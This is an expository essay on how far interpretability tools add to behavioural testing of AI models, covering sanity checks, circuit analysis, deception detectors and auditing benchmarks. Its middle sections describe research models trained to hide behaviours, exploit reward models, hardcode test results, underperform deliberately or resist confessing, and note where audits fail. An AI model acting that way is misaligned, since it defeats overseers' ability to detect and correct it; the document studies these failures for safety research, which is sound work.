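In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance matches.

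*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check for AI. Researchers apply their method to a copy of the network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method produces an equally convincing account of the copy, the original account is not evidence of anything the network learned. The check can take little compute. If the real network scores higher than all 20 randomised copies, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

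Sparse autoencoders, one of the most popular tools for reading activations, have done badly on such checks. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few items, called features, from a long list. A language model then describes each feature from the texts that activate it, for example as "mentions of living rooms". To score the description, researchers test whether a language model can use it to pick out other texts that activate the feature.

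Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised versions of them. In many settings, descriptions of the features scored about as well on the usual metrics for the random models as for the trained ones, even though the features differed. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they continued to respond to one or a few.

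In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave the autoencoder's features random directions and let training change those directions only slightly.

| Test | Fully trained | Kept close to random |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

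Each direction that could move only "slightly" could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for some learning. When the directions could not move at all, the editing score fell to around 0.6. But Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, three of four designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features. The best design found 43%. Korznikov and colleagues regard their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

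### Prediction on new inputs

A description of a feature is a hypothesis about what activates it. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider the evidence for a description weak if the description only fits the examples that suggested it, and moderate if it predicts which unseen texts activate the feature. Stronger evidence comes from correct predictions on difficult cases. For a feature that supposedly responds to living rooms, these might include texts about kitchens and texts that describe a living room without naming it.

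Another test is whether an account helps with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 sets of labelled texts and trained detectors for each label. Some detectors used features from sparse autoencoders, and others applied standard statistical methods directly to the activations. For each set, the researchers chose the detector that did best on validation data and measured its accuracy on new texts.

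Adding the feature-based detectors to the options slightly reduced average accuracy, although they were the apparent best choice for 14 of the 113 sets. They also didn't help on average when training data was scarce or unbalanced. When the new texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language, they often did worse than a simple baseline.

Readable features did have one advantage, in that researchers could see which ones were less relevant. The detector for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for objects from scientific experiments. Dropping the less relevant features made the detector slightly more accurate on the changed texts.

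*Position* (2025), an essay in defence of sparse autoencoders, replies that the negative results concern concepts researchers had already chosen to look for, and that the method is more useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought of. This could matter a great deal for safety, since people cannot test for a failure they have not imagined. But such a discovery is only a hypothesis about the model and has to pass the same tests as any other.

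### Rival accounts

Méloux and colleagues studied whether explanations are unique, using networks small enough to check very large numbers of them. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced this behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a series of logical steps, all consistent with its activations. They also took two different algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

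In other small networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers widened from two neurons to five. The number fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once. Language models learn many tasks, so the problem could be less severe for them, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks so has to show why.

The question matters legally because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability can give auditors and insurers causal evidence that behavioural tests cannot provide. It also warns of "explanation theater", meaning compelling stories that fail under scrutiny. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about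 the same model.

Mahale analysed how the small language model GPT-2 identifies who receives something in a sentence. For example, it should continue "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale ran 15,840 versions of the analysis, using only settings from published software, and used a fixed program to turn the circuit found by each version into a statement for the technical documentation. About half of the analyses produced a statement. Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common attributed it mainly to late layers.

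Part of the disagreement was about the size of the circuit. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, looking only at which layers they pointed to, the disagreement rate was 27%, versus 38% for random circuits. The analyses therefore found something real about the model, but not enough for two auditors to count on agreeing. The study covers one old model and one task.

Bayat Makou and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result when they extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits contained different connections, but those from one group of words generally worked on the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also built networks that used two different mechanisms, and could distinguish them with their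 tests. Different circuits can therefore be different descriptions of one mechanism.

Mahale's circuits, by contrast, had little in common, even in what they did. The studies used different tasks and models, and Mahale varied the method of analysis while Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words. Nobody can yet say which result is more typical.

Rival accounts of a system matter to someone deciding whether to rely on it only if they predict different behaviour in the cases where that person would rely on it. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but predict the same motions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every account that fits the evidence rather than pick one arbitrarily. A user can then rely on the predictions that all the accounts share and treat the other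 predictions as uncertain.

### Detecting deception without known cases

Many researchers hope that interpretability will produce a detector for strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause false beliefs to achieve something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet show that such a detector works, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

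Some apparent deception is only a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without intending to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only a response to the name. Other cases may be role-play. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent. When the president asked whether classified documents were safe, it falsely said they were, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction.

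A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was another model, Qwen, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini had probably accepted the claim, in which case it was not lying.

Wrong labels can make the worse of two detectors look better. Suppose that 20 of 100 examples labelled deceptive are actually role-play. A perfect detector of strategic deception would flag only the other 80, while a crude one that flags any false statement would flag all 100. Even with correct labels, a detector that catches all 30 genuine cases in a test could miss up to about 10% of similar cases, by the 3/n rule.

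Researchers could instead look for any statement a model knows to be false, since such statements are easier to produce, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could also label examples by the model's written reasoning, but then they would count any deception the model does not write about as honest. Training models to deceive raises the same questions about what those models believe and intend.

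Smith and colleagues consider these approaches valuable but insufficient on their own. They also point out that the problem applies equally to interpretability and to detectors that work by questioning the model. A detector developed on simple cases might also work on strategic deception, but confirming that would require the missing examples.

### Whether whitebox evidence is really blackbox evidence

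Nearly all these tests end with someone observing a network's behaviour. If that behaviour is what confirms an account of the internals, whitebox evidence might seem to be blackbox evidence in another form.

But an intervention can create conditions that no available input creates. In the earlier example, an evaluator thinks a model is eight times as likely to be sound as to be test-dependent. If the model recognises every test, no clean record can change these odds. Suppose researchers find an internal step that seems to register whether the model is being tested, and force it to "no". They estimate that a test-dependent model would then misbehave 60% of the time, allowing for the chance that they have the wrong step, and that a sound model would misbehave 1% of the time.

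If the model misbehaves, the odds that it is sound fall to 8 × 0.01/0.60, or about 7 to 1 that it is test-dependent. If it behaves well, they rise to 8 × 0.99/0.40, or about 20 to 1. The researchers still observe behaviour, but they needed access to the internals to set up this test.

Knowing a system's internals also lets engineers judge how far a test result applies. Ariane 5's engineers could have confirmed the upper limit on the numbers its guidance software could handle by testing two numbers on the ground, one below the limit and one above. Because the code treated all numbers above the limit alike, those two results would have applied to every trajectory, even though two results are hardly any evidence when reliability is estimated only from a record of runs without failure.

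How far whitebox evidence extends beyond the tested inputs depends on how complete the account of the internals is. The proof about the hand-built network that compares two numbers covers every input and did not require running the network. In a large language model, researchers usually understand only some of the parts, and a part they have not studied may respond to an unfamiliar input. Successful interventions on such a model, like a clean record, therefore support predictions mainly about inputs similar to those tested.

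*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent may be to run it, just as nobody can predict in detail how an ecosystem will develop without letting it happen. A commenter replied that nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it either, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The essay's author agreed that such coarse predictions are more feasible, but remained somewhat pessimistic about them. Reliance often requires only a coarse prediction, such as that a model will not reveal a user's password, rather than a prediction of every sentence it will write.

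### What people learn from seeing the workings

An account can be correct and still not help the people who use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, using models that predict the prices of New York apartments. The models used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see the model's formula.

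People who saw a formula that used only two facts were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Transparency can therefore help people predict a model while making it harder for them to catch its errors.

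These models were very simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a few interacting components, whereas the median circuit in Mahale's study had 200 connections. People need software to derive predictions from accounts of that size.

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand things. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

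Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found a similar effect with explanations of an AI model's individual predictions. Participants without a technical background became less confident that they understood the model after the researchers tested their understanding. Users who feel they understand a system can check this by predicting its behaviour in several new cases before seeing the results.

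## Experiments on what internals add to behavioural testing

Predicting a model's behaviour in new cases is also a good test of interpretability tools. Researchers can give one auditor (a person or another AI model) a record of the model's behaviour, give a second auditor the same record plus the output of a tool that reads the model's internals, and compare their predictions.

To score an auditor, researchers need to know what there is to find, so they often use planted-behaviour models, which are deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. AI researchers call them model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

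### When a question would have been enough

A tool can do well in such a comparison even if it reveals only what a good question would also have revealed. Suppose a model approves loans only for people who own a home. One auditor sees a few of its decisions and cannot work out the rule, while another works it out with an interpretability tool. If the model would have stated its rule when asked, the experiment shows only that the first auditor should have asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder, where elicitation means getting information out of a model by prompting it.

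They also proved a limit on how much a tool can add. Let D be the transcript of inputs and answers that the auditor has seen, V any explanation the model gave, and W the tool's output. The auditor has to predict Y, the model's yes-or-no answer to a new input X. The best possible predictor with access to W is more accurate than the best possible predictor without it by at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

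The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reduces uncertainty about the answer Y, on average, for someone who already knows D, V and X. If the model has explained its rule fully and correctly, no uncertainty remains, so this quantity is zero and no tool can improve the predictions.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose the best predictor gives "yes" a probability of p. It is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The tool can improve accuracy only by changing p, and the average improvement cannot exceed the average change in p. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, that average change is at most the square root of half the information the tool supplies.

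The formula measures information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A tool that supplies 0.005 nats per answer can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. The limit isn't useful for very informative tools. Resolving a question with two equally likely answers takes 0.69 nats, for which the formula gives a limit of 59 points, but accuracy can rise by only 50 points, from 50% to 100%.

The limit also applies only to perfect predictors. A real auditor may overlook a pattern in the transcript, and a tool that highlights it can help without adding information in this sense. A fair comparison therefore needs an auditor who uses the behavioural evidence well.

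### Finding hidden decision rules

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, each by its own hidden rule. Every input has ten named fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car based on its brand, colour, price and seven other fields. Each rule uses one to four of these fields. They trained a third of the models to explain their rule faithfully and a third to give a confident explanation that cites the wrong fields. The rest had no training in explaining themselves.

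An AI auditor saw a model's decisions on ten random inputs and proposed a rule. A second AI used the rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 new inputs. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, depending on what else the auditor received. Each figure is an average over 240 models, with a margin of error of about two points.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No training to explain | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
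|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Gradient attribution calculates how much a small change in each part of the input would shift the model's output towards yes or no. Relevance patching refines this method. The logit lens translates intermediate activations into the words they favour, and circuit tracing maps how features influence one another.

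The column for faithful explanations shows the elicitation confounder. Relevance patching improves accuracy by 6.4 points over the ten decisions alone, but asking the model for an explanation improves it by 8.8. When explanations are missing or misleading, the two gradient-based methods improve accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. The other whitebox tools give no reliable benefit in any of the three conditions.

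The last row of the table shows the results for a simple program that used no internals. It generated many decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten decisions, and predicted by majority vote. It did about as well as gradient attribution and nearly matched relevance patching on the models with misleading explanations, which makes the gradient-based methods look less impressive. The program had an advantage because it was given the form of the rule, but this better assumption helped almost as much as access to the internals.

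Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools were measuring. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in its relevance patching score, but only 2% of the variation in its logit lens score. Another 47% of the variation in logit lens scores depended on which field it was. The logit lens therefore mostly showed that the model was reading about a brand or a colour, and showed very little about whether the brand or colour affected the decision.

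Whitebox evidence helped most when behavioural evidence was scarce. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points for models that gave no explanation or a misleading one. It was better at revealing which fields mattered than the exact rule. On the four-field rules, the auditor's score for naming the right fields rose from 34 to 57 out of 100, but the accuracy of its predictions rose only from 57% to 61%. Ten decisions are too few to show details such as the exact price above which a model refuses to buy.

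An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor, and gained only another one or two points over relevance patching. Zhong and colleagues consider their setting favourable for interpretability, because the rules are simple and every relevant field has a name. But the auditor could not choose its questions, which seriously handicaps a blackbox audit.

### Finding hidden behaviours in conversation

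Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Asking a model about its hidden behaviour rarely reveals it. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could ask each model anything, usually had one additional tool, and then submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

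The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which was a blackbox one. With this tool, a second AI model wrote up to a hundred varied beginnings of texts, the audited model continued them, and the agent read the results. Similar tools reached 53.2% when they had the audited model write the user's messages and 51.6% when they chose the first words of its answers.

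The effect of whitebox tools depended on how the models were trained. Half had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. With the weaker method, the five whitebox tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models and made almost no difference on conversation-trained ones. With the stronger method, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones.

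The blackbox tools also did much better on some models than on others. The best one succeeded in 83% to 87% of audits of document-trained models, presumably because continuing a text resembles how these models learned their behaviour. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool of either kind improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 tools made the agent less successful. The overall figure of 58.0% therefore depends on the mix of models in the benchmark.

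Some individual results were more favourable to whitebox tools. On one document-trained model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations). With each of two blackbox tools, however, it succeeded in 15. No whitebox tool helped the agent uncover the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, but having the model write the user's messages did, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

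The success rates on AuditBench also help show how much reassurance an audit provides when it finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to 4.5%. On the hardest models, where the average success rate across all tools was 22%, it lowers the chance only to 8%. Even these figures overstate the reassurance, because the agent submits ten guesses every time, and an audit counts as successful even if nine of them are wrong.

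### Evidence that the auditor does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence about a behaviour without making the agent more successful. They call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their records of the audits suggest several causes.

In two thirds of the audits where the agent had a tool for making the model continue a text, it never used the tool. When the agent had to write the beginnings of the texts itself, it found the behaviours only about 15% of the time, while the automated version revealed them reliably. The automated version was better largely because it did not depend on the agent's initiative.

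Tools could also mislead the agent. One whitebox tool, honesty steering, changes a model's activations in a direction meant to make the model more honest. Steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions. The agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

In other audits the agent saw the right evidence but did not recognise it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent also misread blackbox evidence. Summaries of conversations with another model described its growing enthusiasm, which the agent mistook for excessive agreement with the user.

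The benchmark therefore measures the auditor as well as the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best current models. A more capable auditor would probably make better use of whitebox evidence and also ask better questions, so these results do not show whether the blackbox tools' advantage would grow or shrink.

### Finding a hidden objective

In an earlier experiment with human auditors, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Four teams of researchers who did not know the objective investigated the model using training data, sparse autoencoders and behavioural tests. Three of the four teams found the objective.

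The experiment showed that such an audit can succeed, but not how much the internals contributed, because the teams combined several kinds of evidence. A later study by Bricken and colleagues suggests that the training data was very important. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents in that study could find the objective with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents that had given the model its objective. The first autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search those documents.

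Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with a new tool. The target model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had learned from a fictional Oxford study that reward models share 52 biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training had taught it to act on 47 of them. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that these odd behaviours had a common cause.

The new tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two language models that start as copies of the audited model. One describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. With only this tool and conversation, the auditor could find the cause without access to the training data. In a typical successful audit, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions of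 this as a known reward model bias. Sparse autoencoders trained on general data did not reliably help.

This is probably the best evidence so far that reading a model's activations can reveal a hidden objective that questioning misses. There are several reasons to be cautious about it:

- The tool starts as a copy of a model that already knows about the fictional study. Its descriptions may draw on this knowledge as well as on the activation it is describing.
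- Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the earlier scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued.
- The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the auditor found. It also gave no benefit when the auditor could search the early training data, which contained the fictional study.
- A version trained on a later layer of the network never mentioned reward models, and an auditor would not normally know which layer to choose.

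The descriptions can also contain false details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and improved the tool's results on several auditing tasks. They also found that long training can make the tool worse at some of these tasks.

Another recent method gets the model to describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours. With these weights added, another model derived from the same original tends to report what it has learned to do. On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best whitebox tool in the same comparison.

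Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a Llama version of the model with the reward model biases. With the adapter, its responses disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned the objective behind them. They then tested two models that deliberately underperform, which ten earlier methods had failed to detect reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' responses reported some form of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of responses from similar models that don't underperform deliberately. One such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose.

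As with detectors trained on activations, the evidence that an adapter's reports are accurate comes from other models with known behaviours.

### How the construction of test models affects the results

Results from models with planted behaviours are useful only if they also apply to models whose behaviours nobody planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much such results depend on the method of planting. They gave small models one of three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines when a conversation turned to military matters. They made 61 models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often.

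The interpretability tools still did much better on some versions than on others, and the ranking of the versions changed from one behaviour to the next. On average, activation oracles led an auditor to the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the first models, 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating the first models' outputs, and 10.8% in models whose original training data had been altered to include it. The last method is probably closest to how an unwanted behaviour would arise by accident, so benchmarks that use the standard methods may overstate how well interpretability tools work.

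The most successful tools also compared the model's activations with those of the same model before the behaviour was planted. An auditor of a released model usually cannot make this comparison, since there may be no earlier version known to be free of the behaviour.

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that a good test model should show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and, apart from that behaviour, produce text and activations like those of the original model. The paper examined 80 of the models from *Pando* that had not been trained to explain themselves. The quality of their conversation was 85.7% of the original model's, and their written reasoning scored only 46.7% for naturalness. One model had learned to answer yes or no so thoroughly that it gave no reasons when asked for them. Blackbox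 questioning may therefore have done badly on these models partly because they had lost the ability to answer.

The damage can put whitebox tools at a disadvantage as well. Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with the same rules by a different method, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This restored much of what they had lost. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most. Across 19 of the models made by Szablewski and colleagues, the success of the logit lens correlated with general knowledge at 0.76.

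Wang and colleagues then audited 163 medical models with planted biases. Some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, others chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others chose low doses for Asian patients. All three whitebox tools made the racial bias easier to find, but honesty steering made the age bias harder to find. Blackbox audits succeeded mainly on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, and the correlation between audit success and mentioning the bias was 0.79.

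These results do not provide a simple way to correct for unrealistic test models. A whitebox tool revealed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their ability to converse. The findings are also correlations, so something other than the damage to the models' abilities may explain them. But they give good reason to distrust any ranking of tools based on models made in only one way.

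### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to test interpretability tools on naturally occurring behaviours. An AI agent looks for odd responses to real users' prompts, edits the prompts, and measures how the responses change. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misread a line of code that picks a random number. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the code called its two settings "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the code called them "a" and "b".

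An auditor then sees the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The researchers have already tried the edit, so they know whether it does without having planted anything.

Auditors did no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the conversation alone, although all three tools had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours. The main auditor was Claude Opus 4.8, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool but could not improve the result. The auditors took the tools' outputs into account, but the outputs misled them about as often as they helped.

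Karvonen and colleagues suggest an explanation. A planted behaviour often shows up in a model's activations as a topic unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, like the words "max" and "min", so the auditor learns nothing new from seeing that the model is processing them. The auditor needs to know that the words cause the mistake, and the natural language autoencoder's output included such a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

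They also trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own responses. Both improved, but neither predicted its own responses better than the other model did after training on the same data. The models had apparently learned from the record of behaviour rather than from special access to their own internals.

The result does not cover interventions on a model's activations, which the study excluded because they would come close to trying out the edit. The study also tested questions that a simple edit to the prompt can answer, and these don't require an interpretability tool. Such tools matter most for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones, though it is not conclusive.

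A real hidden objective might resemble the planted ones more than it resembles a misread line of code, since it too would be absent from the conversation. Tools that read activations could then be more useful for finding it than these results suggest. But the objective would probably have emerged gradually during ordinary training, and Szablewski and colleagues' closest imitation of that process produced some of the models that were hardest to read.

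## Arguments that one kind of evidence is enough

Interpretability tools added little to behavioural testing in most of these experiments, but that does not settle whether people need to understand a system before they rely on it. Some writers argue that behavioural evidence is enough, while others think important decisions require understanding.

### Shen's argument for behaviour

Shen ranks access to a model on a ladder. At level 0, people do not know that the model exists, even if it is making decisions about them. At level 1 they know about it but have little ability to run it. At level 2 they can run it at will, and at level 3 they can also see how it reaches its decisions. The argument for level 2 runs as follows:

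1. Trusting a model means expecting it to keep to a contract, such as diagnosing accurately, and whether it does so is a matter of its behaviour.
2. Someone at level 2 can run the model on any data and any task, and can therefore collect evidence about any of its behaviour.
3. Level 2 is therefore sufficient for judging whether to trust the model, and level 3 is unnecessary.

The argument treats a model as a fixed function, which gives the same output whenever and wherever it receives the same input, including any random numbers it uses. Someone at level 2 could then expose even a model that recognises tests by giving it an input identical to one from real use. But they would have to find that input. Even if every prompt were exactly 100 words long and used a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there would be about 10^470 possible prompts. And no one yet has the emails and web pages that an agent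 will read next year. Being able to observe any behaviour doesn't give someone evidence about all of it, and Shen acknowledges that trust may take an enormous amount of testing in practice.

Shen also argues that many real problems require running the model, not just understanding it. Programmers may trust a short program after reading it, but they test long ones. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned of bugs in some code because he had only proved it correct, not tried it. Shen adds that, for some programs, nobody can answer certain questions about their behaviour without running them. But the theorems behind this claim also limit testing. Running a program can show that it stops, but if it is still running after a year, the person running it does not know whether it ever will.

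Shen accepts that understanding can be enough when both the model and the contract are simple, as with the two-neuron network that compares two numbers. The claim that understanding is not enough for complex models is therefore about current practice, and may not hold if methods improve.

### What counts as evidence about behaviour

In Shen's account, the evidence for trusting a model consists of behaviour certificates, each of which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about behaviour. Some certificates come from running the model, and others from its design or training. For example, if a network receives no information about the order of the items in a list and averages its results over all of them, its output cannot depend on their order. A developer can prove this from the design without running the network.

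Another of Shen's examples is an image classifier that recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon that often appears next to it. Someone who discovers this can predict that the classifier will probably misclassify pictures of sauce without a spoon and pictures of a spoon without sauce.

Shen proposes grading certificates from 1 to 5 on whether the conclusion follows, how relevant it is to the contract, and how easy it is to understand. A mathematical proof might score 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for relevance. The proof about lists, for instance, does not show whether the network gives good medical advice.

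In this account, the evidence is about behaviour but may come from the system's internals. Someone who acts on the discovery about spoons is making a partly whitebox judgement. Shen therefore has little disagreement with an engineer who predicts behaviour from a mechanism. Shen disagrees with people who think trust requires understanding a model even when they could predict its behaviour without understanding it.

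Shen considers interpretability most useful for finding faults. If a model relies on one bad cue, it will fail on certain inputs, but relying on dozens of sensible cues does not guarantee that it will do well. This is true, but tests can also reveal faults without guaranteeing that a model will do well.

### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. It adapts process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2019) developed the idea for computer simulations, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning. In outline, the argument is:

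1. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable.
2. An algorithm is reliable if it tends to produce true outputs.
3. Evidence from outside the algorithm can show that it has this tendency.
4. A person can therefore be justified in believing its outputs without seeing how it produced them.

Durán compares confidence in an algorithm with confidence in a microscope. Scientists have confidence in a microscope because it was built according to the laws of optics, trained people use it, and other scientists can accept or reject what those people report. For algorithms, the corresponding evidence includes technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by the research community. Durán and Pozzi describe how BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment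 for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team became more cautious about recommending it for them.

On this view, an algorithm has to be disposed to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up, so a good track record is not enough. Durán illustrates the difference with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from ID photos. It was right about 95% of the time on some 1,850 photos. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photos.

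Durán nevertheless denies that the network's outputs justify any belief about who is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network has no connection to what researchers know about them. So even Durán, who defends opaque algorithms, does not accept high test accuracy as sufficient.

Durán also argues that transparency would not help here, because showing which facial features led to a classification does not justify the classification. That is correct, but it overlooks that transparency can also reveal reasons to reject a classification. A judge who learns that the network relies on the curve of a person's mouth has an excellent reason to ignore its classification. Durán mentions in a footnote that a defender of explainable AI could make a similar reply.

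Another objection to transparency is that it leads to a regress. Durán and Pozzi point out that researchers usually explain an opaque algorithm with a second program, which may be biased or wrong. Explaining the second program requires a third, and so on. But validation has the same problem, since somebody has to check the test data and the answer key. These can be wrong too, as the errors in the customer-service benchmark show. Researchers can also test an explanation by intervening on the network, without needing another explanation.

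A more serious difficulty for computational reliabilism is that someone can be justified in believing a system's output without being justified in relying on it. Suppose that a system is right 95% of the time when it classifies a mole as harmless. A doctor can reasonably believe that such a mole is harmless, even though the chance of cancer is 1 in 20. But if missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, the doctor should still do the biopsy, because skipping it is justified only if the chance of cancer is below 1 in 101.

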